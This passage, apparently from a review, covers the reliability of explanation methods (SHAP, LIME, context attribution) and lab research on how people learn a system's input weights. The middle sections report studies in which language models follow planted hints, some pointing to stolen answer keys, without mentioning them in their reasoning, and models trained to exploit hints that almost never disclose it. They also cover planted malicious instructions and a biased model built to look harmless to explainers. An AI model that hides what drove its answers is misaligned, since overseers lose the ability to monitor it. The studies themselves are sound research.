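Both methods draw random samples, so a second run on the same case gives slightly different numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation by explaining a model's output for 120 people. Patel had trained the model, which consisted of 200 decision trees, on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Between two runs, age's share of the total credit typically changed by 0.09 percentage points with KernelSHAP and 0.44 with LIME. These changes are small, and the three most influential inputs usually stayed the same. KernelSHAP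 may have varied less partly because it used more computation. It sampled 1,500 groups for each explanation and averaged each group over 40 background cases, while LIME used 5,000 altered copies.

Other recent tests also tend to favour SHAP. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, and LIME more stable than randomly generated explanations. DiCE, which looks for altered cases that produce a different output, did little better than random. Displays that show how far an input must move before the output changes may also be unstable, because they depend on a similar search.

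LIME's stability also depends on the model and the input it is explaining. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested it on models that make predictions from recorded sequences of events. LIME's explanations became less stable as the sequences grew longer. The correlation was strong for a neural network (−0.66) and weak for a tree-based model (−0.16). On a set of German credit records, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME a stability score of 0.79 with one tree-based model and 0.64 with another. SHAP's scores were higher.

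*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) was more critical of both methods. When it applied them to a neural network, their average stability scores fell below 0.50, its threshold for high instability, and it left them out of its main analysis. These papers define stability differently, so their scores aren't comparable. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, found no agreed standard for evaluating them. A designer has to rerun the explanation on the system itself to find out how much a displayed number will vary.

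### Small changes to the data

Patel also rounded people's ages before the model received them. In one version, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. Across six ways of rounding, the model's yes-or-no prediction changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of the 120 people, and its accuracy on new cases barely fell. For 45% to 94% of the people, the prediction stayed the same while the SHAP value for age moved further than it did in 95% of reruns without rounding. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so an operator shown only the top three inputs would have noticed nothing. Anyone comparing the size of age's contribution with that of occupation would have seen different numbers.

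It makes sense that the numbers changed, since the model was receiving different ages. Patel proves that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same values whether the rounding is treated as part of the model or as a change to the person's data and the background cases. SHAP values must also add up to the output minus the background average, so any shift in the output must be attributed to some input, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than it varies between reruns in only two of the six versions, but that may reflect this difference in arithmetic rather than a sounder explanation. Either way, when engineers change how a system stores its data, checking that its advice is unchanged does not confirm that its explanations are unchanged.

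The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem either. KernelSHAP's values added up correctly to about 16 decimal places, because the method forces them to. LIME's straight-line formula accounted for a median of about 55% of the variation in output near each case, and that figure barely changed however Patel rounded the ages.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed. In interviews for the paper, 84% of practitioners said they had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traced some of the confusion to the choice of baseline.

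*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements are weak evidence about which method is at fault, because the methods calculated different quantities. Under its protocol, the analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way, then compares how they treat absent inputs. If the methods still differ after the analyst has matched the baseline and the way of altering inputs, or if one method gives different rankings on different runs, the analyst has found a real instability. By this standard, the disagreement between LIME and SHAP over B's weather is not a defect in either method, though it would be a defect in a display that labelled both numbers "importance".

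### Correlated inputs

Inputs that rise and fall together cause a problem that more computing time can't fix. Suppose a model reads two rain gauges, $g_1$ and $g_2$, that have always agreed, and its output is

$$f = a\,g_1 + (1-a)\,g_2$$

Both gauges now read 10 points above their average. The model gives the same output on every real case for any $a$ from 0 to 1, so the data cannot determine which version training produces. How SHAP splits the credit depends on how it fills in an absent input.

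Marginal Shapley values replace a missing reading with background readings, regardless of what the other gauge shows. The first gauge then gets $10a$ points of credit and the second gets $10(1-a)$. If $a$ is 1, the model doesn't use the second gauge, which correctly gets no credit. But this calculation requires running the model with one gauge showing heavy rain and the other showing none, a combination that never occurs in the data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such impossible combinations can produce misleading results when inputs are highly correlated. The problem is worst in a variant that draws every absent input separately, which the analysts in the paper's study rated the clearest.

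Conditional Shapley values fill in a missing gauge only with readings consistent with the gauge that is present. Either gauge alone then reveals the other, so each gets 5 points whatever the value of $a$, even if the model never reads one of them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes this property but mainly uses conditional values, on the view that they reflect the information a model relies on. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, describes marginal values as misleading when inputs depend heavily on each other.

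When an operator's second gauge fails, only the marginal version shows whether the model uses that gauge. But this version relies on the model's behaviour in situations that nobody has had reason to test, so it can be abused. Patel cites earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can build a biased model that shows no bias on the artificial cases LIME and SHAP generate, so that its explanations look harmless.

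### Planting a hint in a question

A language model's inputs are the words in its prompt. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning looks like an account of which inputs mattered. To test whether it is, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one the model chose. If the model switches to the hinted option, they conclude that the hint influenced the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 and found that hints often changed answers without appearing in the reasoning.

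Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- the model's own supposed earlier answer
- a visual pattern
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- information about the automatic grader
- an answer obtained without authorisation

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Rewarding a model for correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. In a further experiment, models trained with rewards for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

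Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, excluding those where he only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had almost no relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge was more lenient.

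The scores depended heavily on the choice of judge. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same cases in two other ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, and the same search followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%. The table compares the panel method with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | Cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
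|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods differ most for the professor. Nearly every reasoning text mentioned the professor, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted only those in which the answer appeared to depend on the professor's view. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A published mention rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge's criterion is reported with it.

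Operators often see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. When the answer followed the hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%. The search accepted words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which a model might use without referring to the hint, so the true share of cases in which neither mentioned the hint could be higher.

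### Tighter versions of the hint test

An answer can also change by chance. A model that answers inconsistently will sometimes give the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, and the test will then wrongly count its reasoning as leaving out the hint's influence. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by asking for open-ended answers, which are unlikely to match the hint by chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) ran three small models 200 to 500 times on each question, with and without hints. That many runs show how much a hint changes the frequency of an answer, which measures its influence better than a single changed answer does.

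Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measured how often models followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often they chose the same option with no hint. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 science questions that it could usually answer. With a simple hint, the difference was positive for every model. The smallest was 3 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's was 38. They also tried hints that take calculation to decode, such as an arithmetic expression whose result picks out an option. With these hints, most models' rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell almost to the no-hint rate, and GPT-5.5's difference was 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always disclosed it.

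These results support Emmons and colleagues' 2025 argument, based on tests of Google's Gemini models, that if a model can't use an input without working something out in writing, the input has to show up in the text. Dhoot and colleagues caution that when models follow a hint less often, it might only mean that they are less willing to act on it once they reason about it. They also found that one model had to work through the same puzzle in writing that another could solve without doing so, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to the next. The difficulty for operators is that a plain fact in the prompt, such as an expert's stated opinion, is the easiest kind of input to use and also the kind that the reasoning is more likely to leave out.

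Training can make the omissions worse. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the models increasingly followed wrong hints while seldom mentioning them. With changes to the training method, they followed wrong hints less often and mentioned them more often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without planted hints and still found reasoning that did not match how models reached their answers.

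### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse a false account with an incomplete one, since a short text can't list everything that went into an answer. They first reproduced the familiar result, in which at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. Then they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, which suggests that the text had some influence on the answer even though it left out the hint.

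They also sampled many reasoning texts for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and under 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Some rise with more samples is inevitable, since a model that mentions a hint 10% of the time has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 texts. The result still separates hints that a model occasionally mentions from hints that it almost never does.

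The objection refutes the claim that all such reasoning is fabricated. It helps an operator less, because an operator reads one text and needs that text to name the input that decided the advice. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a position that fits both sets of results. They would keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but would not accept it as an explanation without a separate check.

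### Removing parts of the context

One such check, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), finds which sentences in a prompt led to a response by deleting some of them, without using what the model writes about itself. It splits the supplied text into sentences, deletes a random selection, and calculates the probability $p$ that the model would still produce its original response. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits a straight-line formula that predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from which sentences are present. The fitting procedure pushes most coefficients to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. Each remaining coefficient is the score for its sentence.

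In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs and could have missed two sentences that state the same fact, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Random deletions sometimes remove both, so both get credit, but the formula then wrongly predicts that removing only one would matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and recording how far the probability of the response fell. With 32 deletions, their method matched or beat scores based on the model's attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. They also planted malicious instructions in the text. When an instruction had changed the response, the method ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

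Sources are harder to identify in a long conversation, because an early message may affect the response only through later ones. *Tokengeist* (2026) retested the method on conversations in which a model carries out tasks. With one 7-billion-parameter model, a single application found 41.6% of the true sources. Working backwards through the conversation by applying the method again to each source it found raised this to 85.7%. Each application required 64 passes through the model, compared with one for methods that read attention weights.

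The method also needs the model's output probabilities, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes, and the companies that sell access to leading models often don't provide them. That paper proposes an alternative that uses a fixed number of queries. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few queries are needed to approximate the effect of removing each part in turn. An operator who needs an answer within seconds can't wait for dozens of extra runs of a large model unless the runs happen in parallel.

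### Working with a known error

A measure with all these faults can still be useful if its error is known, just as a pilot can use an altimeter known to read 50 feet high. Reruns measure the random part of the error. Deletions not used to fit the scores show how well those scores predict the system's behaviour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran this test, which works equally well when an engineer replaces a sensor reading with another plausible value.

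Distance to change is the easiest quantity to verify. If a display shows that 6.7 more points for airport A's weather would reverse the advice, an engineer can run the advisor with 6.6 and 6.8 more points and check whether the advice switches between them. Testing smaller increases would show whether it switches earlier. Contributions have no comparable test because their values depend on a baseline that somebody chose.

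For hint studies, the judge's error has to be known in both directions. Suppose a judge catches a share $s$ of the real mentions and wrongly credits a share $e$ of the texts that contain none. If the true mention rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$r = s\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{r-e}{s-e}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, a true rate of 20% is measured as 34%, and the formula recovers the 20%. This judge would agree with a perfect one in 82% of cases. A judge that never gave false credit but caught only a tenth of the real mentions would also agree in 82% of cases, but its measured rate would be 2%. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against their own labels and found 80% agreement, which is a useful check, but agreement alone isn't enough for this correction. The correction also applies only to rates, so it can't show whether the explanation on an operator's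 screen is wrong.

Explanations can also name inputs that had no effect. Young's mention rates exclude this error because they count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. To measure it, researchers would have to count how often the reasoning gives the hint as a reason when the answer stayed the same.

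## Laboratory studies of how people learn which inputs matter

Most operators have no display that shows each input's influence. They learn what a system responds to by watching it, reading its manual or trying the controls. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people learn the relationships between inputs and outcomes, mainly by asking them to predict an uncertain quantity from several inputs. In a few experiments, people had to predict a machine's behavior or control the machine.

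### Learning from examples

In a multiple-cue learning experiment, a person sees several inputs, predicts a number and is usually then shown the correct one. The person does this for a hundred or more trials without being told how the inputs combine. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, describes a 1965 experiment by Todd and Hammond. Each card showed a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. The 72 students had to estimate a number on the back of the card from the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and pointer.

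People can learn such tasks fairly well. In another experiment from 1965, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three inputs, whose ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The weights that best described the participants' predictions were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. These weights were clearly in the right order after the first 40 trials, but too close together.

The same researchers tested 29 nurses on a task whose weights changed halfway. The inputs had weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the first 100 trials, and the same weights in reverse order for the next 100. The nurses' predictions reflected the right order within the first 20 trials, but after the change they didn't do so again until the third block of 20. An operator faces a similar change when a software update alters how a system uses its inputs, but may have had years to get used to the old weights.

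Researchers usually analyse these experiments with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the inputs are like a lens through which a person views something they can't observe directly. One side of the lens represents how the inputs relate to the true state of affairs, and the other represents how they relate to the person's judgment.

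In a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, ten clinical psychologists judged the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's judgments and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. The correlation may have been limited because the inkblots reveal little about IQ, because the clinicians weighted the factors badly, or because they judged similar patients differently.

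### The lens model equation

To separate these possibilities, an analyst fits two weighted sums to the same inputs. One predicts the true outcome $Y_e$, and the other predicts the person's judgment $Y_s$. Each leaves an error:

$$Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$$

The lens model equation expresses the correlation $r$ between the outcome and the judgment in terms of these parts:

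$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$ is achievement, the correlation between $Y_e$ and $Y_s$.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the task, the correlation between $Y_e$ and $\hat{Y}_e$.
- $R_s$ is the person's consistency, the correlation between $Y_s$ and $\hat{Y}_s$.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between $\hat{Y}_e$ and $\hat{Y}_s$. It is high when the person's weights resemble the true ones.
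- $C$ is the correlation between the errors $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$. It can be above zero if the person uses an input that the analyst left out or correctly uses a relationship that a weighted sum can't express.

The first product is the part of the agreement that comes from the two weighted sums, and the second is the part that comes from the correlation between their errors. There are no mixed terms because a least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the inputs.

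The best possible correlation with the outcome, $R_e$, was 0.83, and the 57 participants' consistency, $R_s$, was about 0.90. Their predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the ideal predictions. That correlation equals $G \times R_s$, so $G$ was about 0.94. The equation's first product is then 0.83 × 0.85, or 0.71, close to the observed achievement of 0.73. The task's randomness limited their achievement most, followed by inconsistency and then by wrong weights.

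### Predicting an automated system

The same equation applies when a person predicts an automated system's output instead of a natural outcome. Achievement then measures simulation accuracy, which is how closely the person can predict the output from the inputs. If the system calculates a weighted sum and the person can see every input, $R_e$ is 1, the second product disappears and

$$r = G\,R_s$$

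An operator with $G = 0.9$ and $R_s = 0.7$ and an operator with $G = 0.7$ and $R_s = 0.9$ both have a simulation accuracy of 0.63, but they need different help. The first operator has nearly the right weights and would reach 0.9 by applying them with perfect consistency. Learning the exact weights would raise this operator's accuracy only to 0.7. The second operator is more consistent but has less accurate weights, and would reach 0.9 by learning the correct ones.

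$G$ can be high even when a belief about the weights is badly wrong. In the airport example, the advisor gives weather, runway and services weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that the differences between the two airports' scores vary independently and by the same amount. If $w$ is the list of the system's weights and $u$ is the pilot's, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}}$$

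If the differences also follow bell curves centred on zero and fuel is plentiful, a perfectly consistent pilot will expect the wrong airport on a fraction $\arccos(G)/\pi$ of flights.

| Pilot's belief | G | Flights with a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Services don't count | 0.99 | 5% |
| An unused input counts as much as the runway | 0.91 | 13% |
| All three inputs count equally | 0.85 | 18% |
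| Services count most and weather least | 0.46 | 35% |

A pilot who gives an unused input the same weight as the runway when predicting the advice would be correct on 87% of flights. An examiner testing the pilot on ordinary cases could easily miss the mistake, but changing only the unused input would expose it, because the pilot would expect the advisor's totals to change. In real judgments, irrelevant information can also weaken people's use of the relevant inputs, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

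Constant errors also don't affect the correlation. A pilot who always predicts a lead 5 points too high has an $r$ of 1, but will sometimes name the wrong airport.

No weighted sum exactly fits the output of a system with limits and switches, such as the advisor's fuel rule, so $R_e$ is below 1 and $C$ affects simulation accuracy. With $R_e = 0.9$, $R_s = 0.8$, $G = 0.9$ and $C = 0$, accuracy is 0.65. If the pilot also understands enough of the fuel rule to raise $C$ to 0.5, accuracy rises to 0.78.

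### Results across 78 papers

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, task predictability 0.79 and $C$ only 0.05.

The most relevant figure for a linear automated system with visible inputs is the product of matching and consistency, which averaged 0.66. People might do better with a real machine. Across all the tasks, neither matching nor consistency correlated much with how predictable the task was. In studies of natural tasks outside the laboratory, however, people were more consistent when the task was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52).

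Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three inputs and 0.71 with more than three, which is discouraging for anyone supervising a system with dozens of inputs. Achievement also varied with how the inputs were weighted. It was highest (0.66) when all inputs had equal weight and lowest (0.51) when each input outweighed all the smaller ones combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people start with simple expectations, which equal weights happen to fit. In a 1963 experiment by Uhl, however, 80 students did worst when the weights differed slightly, a little better when they were equal and much better when they differed widely. Uhl had only ten students per task, but his comparison was controlled, whereas the tasks in the meta-analysis differed in many other ways.

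Researchers disagree about whether wrong weights or inconsistency does more harm. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes from lens model research that inconsistency usually limits human judgment more. The meta-analysis partly supports this. A weighted sum fitted to a person's own judgments, which applies the person's weights consistently, would have an average achievement of 0.64, against 0.55 for the people themselves. But achievement across tasks was more closely related to matching (0.77) than to consistency (0.52). The medians help reconcile these findings. Median matching was 0.91 and median consistency 0.83, so inconsistency lowers achievement more in a typical task. In a minority of tasks, people's weights were badly wrong, and those tasks account for much of the variation in achievement.

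But a low $R_s$ doesn't prove that someone is inconsistent. A person who applies a nonlinear rule with perfect consistency also gets a low value, because a weighted sum fits their judgments poorly. Azuma and Cronbach found in 1966 that learners divided the cases into groups and worked out a separate rule for each. Weights calculated over all the trials describe such learners badly. This way of learning might suit an automated system that follows different rules in different conditions.

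### Why outcomes teach weights slowly

The most common feedback in these experiments is the correct answer after each prediction. In the environments where people had a chance to learn, they completed 103 trials on average, and the product of matching and consistency rose from about 0.51 to about 0.71, so they still had a good deal to learn.

One reason is that a single outcome can fit many sets of weights. In the example, a pilot who believes that the advisor weights all three scores equally would calculate totals of 63 for airport A and 80 for airport B, and expect it to recommend B. The advisor does recommend B, but its totals are 71 and 75. Because the prediction was correct, the pilot has no reason to reconsider the mistaken belief about the weights. When a prediction fails, the pilot learns that some weight is wrong but not which one.

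A display that showed B's lead as a number would give the pilot far more information. Three flights with sufficiently different scores would be enough to determine all three weights, but the pilot would have to solve three equations, and few people would do that in their heads.

Learning from outcomes is even harder when the task is unpredictable. When $R_e$ is 0.79, the inputs can't account for 38% of the variance in the outcome, so even a person with perfect weights will often be wrong. Adjusting the weights after each error makes their predictions less consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work in which outcome feedback helped in simple tasks with two inputs but not in complex, uncertain ones, where it could even hold learning back. A deterministic system with visible inputs has no such randomness, so learning from outcomes may be easier there than the laboratory results suggest.

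More trials don't help a person tell apart two inputs that always move together, like the two rain gauges. Karelaia and Hogarth nevertheless found the biggest advantage of learning in tasks with strongly related inputs, where the product of matching and consistency averaged 0.83 with a chance to learn and 0.46 without. With unrelated inputs, it averaged 0.73 with and 0.72 without. These are comparisons between different studies, and only 25 environments had strongly related inputs. High scores with strongly related inputs don't show that people knew what each input did, since related inputs can stand in for one another in a prediction.

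### Telling people about the task

Instead of giving learners more examples, experimenters can tell them about the weights. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* how Hammond used the lens model equation to measure the value of different kinds of feedback. In his 1965 experiment with Todd, some students could compare their reliance on each input with its true relationship to the answer. This comparison helped more than seeing the correct answer after each trial, and students who received both did no better than those who received only the comparison.

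The comparison combines information about the task with information about the learner. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, separated them. They asked 133 students to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. The students returned a week later, received one of five kinds of feedback and repeated the task. Task information described the true relationships between the inputs and the number of wins. Cognitive information described how the student had used the inputs. Functional validity information described how the student's judgments related to the true results. The five groups received:

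- task information
- cognitive information
- both of these
- all three kinds
- no feedback

All three groups given task information outperformed the group with no feedback. Students given information only about their own judgments did not, and adding this information to task information did not improve performance further. The students rated every kind of feedback about equally understandable and helpful, so their ratings didn't show which kinds worked. They repeated the task in the same session as the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

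The meta-analysis gives a less clear picture. This table shows how much the product of matching and consistency improved with each type of feedback.

| Feedback | Tasks | Starting level | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Correct answers | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Information about the learner's judgments | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Information about the task | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

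The average gains, in which people without feedback appear to improve more than people who saw the correct answers, are misleading because the groups started at different levels, people who start low have more room to improve, and some tasks used more than one kind of feedback. After adjusting for starting level and other differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain, while correct answers and information about the learner had no detectable benefit. Task information did not significantly improve achievement itself in their analysis, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that it helps than the pooled results.

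A sensitivity display could give an operator task information during work. Information about the operator's own weights requires a record of many past judgments, and on this evidence it isn't worth collecting to teach the weights. Neither kind of information directly corrects inconsistency, since an operator can know the right weights and still apply them unevenly.

### Predicting an automated judge

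In most lens model experiments, people judge something in the world. Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, extended the method to people who work with an automated system that makes the same judgment. They measured how accurate the person and the system were, how much the two disagreed, how far the person moved towards the system's judgment and how well the person could predict that judgment.

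Yoon, He and Bolton describe the task, a simplified version of predicting air traffic conflicts, in *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis*. A cockpit display showed the participant's own aircraft at the centre and another aircraft approaching at the same altitude. After watching for 15 to 30 seconds, the participant estimated the probability that the two would come within 5 nautical miles of each other. This was hard because the speed, heading and position readings contained random errors. If the heading reading was off by only a few degrees, an aircraft that was still far away could pass well clear or come dangerously close.

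Sixteen people took part in three phases, with up to 180 trials in each. They made judgments alone in the first phase, worked with the automation's judgments in the second, and predicted the automation's judgments in the third. Bass and Pritchett varied, between participants, the sensor noise during training and whether the display included information about the automation's strategy for making its judgments.

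The display information affected how much people disagreed with the automation and how far they compromised with it. Participants also learned from the automation over time. Those who were better at judging conflicts on their own were better at predicting the automation. In Bass and Pritchett (2002), *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, an earlier account of the method, this relationship was only a trend. The same account reports that the better judges tended to think their judgments were closer to the automation's than they were. Men had also been more accurate than women before participants saw the automation's judgments, but the difference disappeared afterwards.

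An analyst can measure such a mistaken sense of agreement by comparing two correlations. Actual similarity is the correlation between a person's own judgments and the system's judgments. Assumed similarity is the correlation between the person's own judgments and their predictions of the system's judgments. If assumed similarity is higher, the person is projecting their own way of judging onto the system.

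Projection may also explain why good judges predict the automation well. Suppose a person's judgments correlate at 0.8 with the true probability of conflict, the automation's correlate at 0.9, and their errors are independent. The person's judgments then correlate at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, with the automation's. If this person assumes that the automation agrees with them, their simulation accuracy is 0.72 even if they know nothing about how it works. A person whose judgments correlate at only 0.4 with the truth would get 0.36 by the same method. To test whether operators understand the system, an experimenter has to include cases where the system and a competent person should disagree, for instance because the system ignores an input that the person considers important.

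Yoon and colleagues reanalysed 45 training trials from six of the participants. The two least accurate participants of the six gave higher probabilities of conflict when the expected distance between the aircraft was greater, which is the wrong direction. People can evidently misjudge the direction of an input's effect even when it seems obvious, as here.

A neural network also described the six people's judgments better than a weighted sum did, so some of the apparent inconsistency in the lens model analysis may have been a nonlinear strategy. This evidence is weak because Yoon and colleagues fitted the network and measured its accuracy on the same 45 trials, and a flexible model can fit accidental patterns in so few cases. But the network fit the true probabilities of conflict less well than the weighted sum did, so it didn't fit everything better.

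### Learning by changing settings

In all these experiments, people could only observe the inputs. An operator with a simulator or a harmless control can also change an input and see what happens. In the airport example, a pilot could raise A's weather score from 80 to 90 and see the advice switch to A, then try 85 (B), 87 (A) and 86 (B). These four trials show that the advice switches between 86 and 87, so the weather score has to rise by between 6 and 7 points. A similar search would show that A's runway score has to rise by between 13 and 14 points, about twice as much, so weather must have about twice the weight. The pilot could learn this from the recommendations alone, but it would take many more flights by passive observation.

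Learning to control a system is different from learning to describe it, however. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to manage simulated systems. One was a sugar factory, where the participant set the size of the workforce and tried to keep production at a target. The rule was

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

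Here $P_t$ is the present output in thousands of tons, $W_t$ is the workforce in hundreds, $P_{t-1}$ is the previous output and $\varepsilon_t$ is a small random amount. The previous output is easy to overlook as an input. If output is 6,000 tons and the manager keeps the workforce at 900, output goes to 12,000, back to 6,000, then to 12,000 again, ignoring the random amount. Someone who doesn't know that the previous output matters would see large swings with no change in the workforce, and could conclude that the workforce has little effect.

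Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. People may have controlled the systems by remembering which action had worked in which situation. This would be enough to keep a factory near its target without any general idea of how it responds. Brunswik and Herma had found a similar discrepancy in 1951, when people's learned expectations about the weight of objects contradicted what they were learning consciously.

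An operator who handles a system well in normal conditions may therefore be unable to say what it would do with a failed sensor. An operator may also be able to state the rules without being able to use them, and an examiner who asks only about the rules could pass that person. Training programmes need separate tests of control, explanation and prediction.

People also explore less systematically when they are trying to reach a target, as operators at work nearly always are. In *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure*, Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) had people learn a simulated system by changing its inputs. Those who were free to explore learned more about its structure than those who had to reach particular output values. Someone aiming for a target tends to change several inputs at once, and then can't tell which of them produced the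 result.

Varying one input at a time can mislead pilots, just as it misleads engineers testing a model. A pilot who starts the simulator with 20 minutes of fuel and varies only the weather might conclude that the advisor doesn't use weather at all. Trying other starting situations would correct this, but the pilot has to suspect that fuel matters to choose them well.

### From students to trained operators

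Most participants in these experiments were not experts. Karelaia and Hogarth classified them as novices in 200 environments and as experts in 27. The experts' weights matched the task less well than the novices' (0.68 against 0.83), but the experts' tasks were also less predictable and less linear. Once the analysis allowed for these differences, experts and novices matched equally well, and experts were more consistent.

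Professional experience might therefore make operators' predictions of an automated system more consistent without making their beliefs about it more accurate. But these experts were judging matters in their own field, such as disease, not the behaviour of a program. A physician may know how strongly a test result indicates an illness without knowing how much weight the software gives it. Expertise could even mislead an operator who assumes that the system weighs the evidence as a good physician would.

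Laboratory tasks are also simpler than real ones. Every field study in the meta-analysis had more than three inputs, compared with 24% of the laboratory studies. The inputs were unrelated to one another in 62% of the laboratory studies and in none of the field studies. Even so, average achievement was similar, at 0.56 in the laboratory and 0.52 in the field. Many of the field tasks also required people to work out the inputs. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study in which physicians had to read biopsy slides before they could judge the severity of a patient's Hodgkin's disease. Operators of automated systems usually have the readings in front of them, so in that respect the laboratory tasks are closer to their work.

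The six people in Yoon and colleagues' reanalysis were engineering undergraduates, and pilots would know much more about how aircraft converge. Pilots also work for years, whereas most experiments last a few hours, but those years provide less practice than their length suggests. Participants in an experiment make a prediction on every trial and then find out whether it was right. An operator who reads the system's advice and follows it makes no prediction, so a wrong belief about the inputs never produces a visible error. Instructors could restore this feedback by having operators predict the advice before seeing it, using cases in which common mistaken beliefs lead to the wrong answer.

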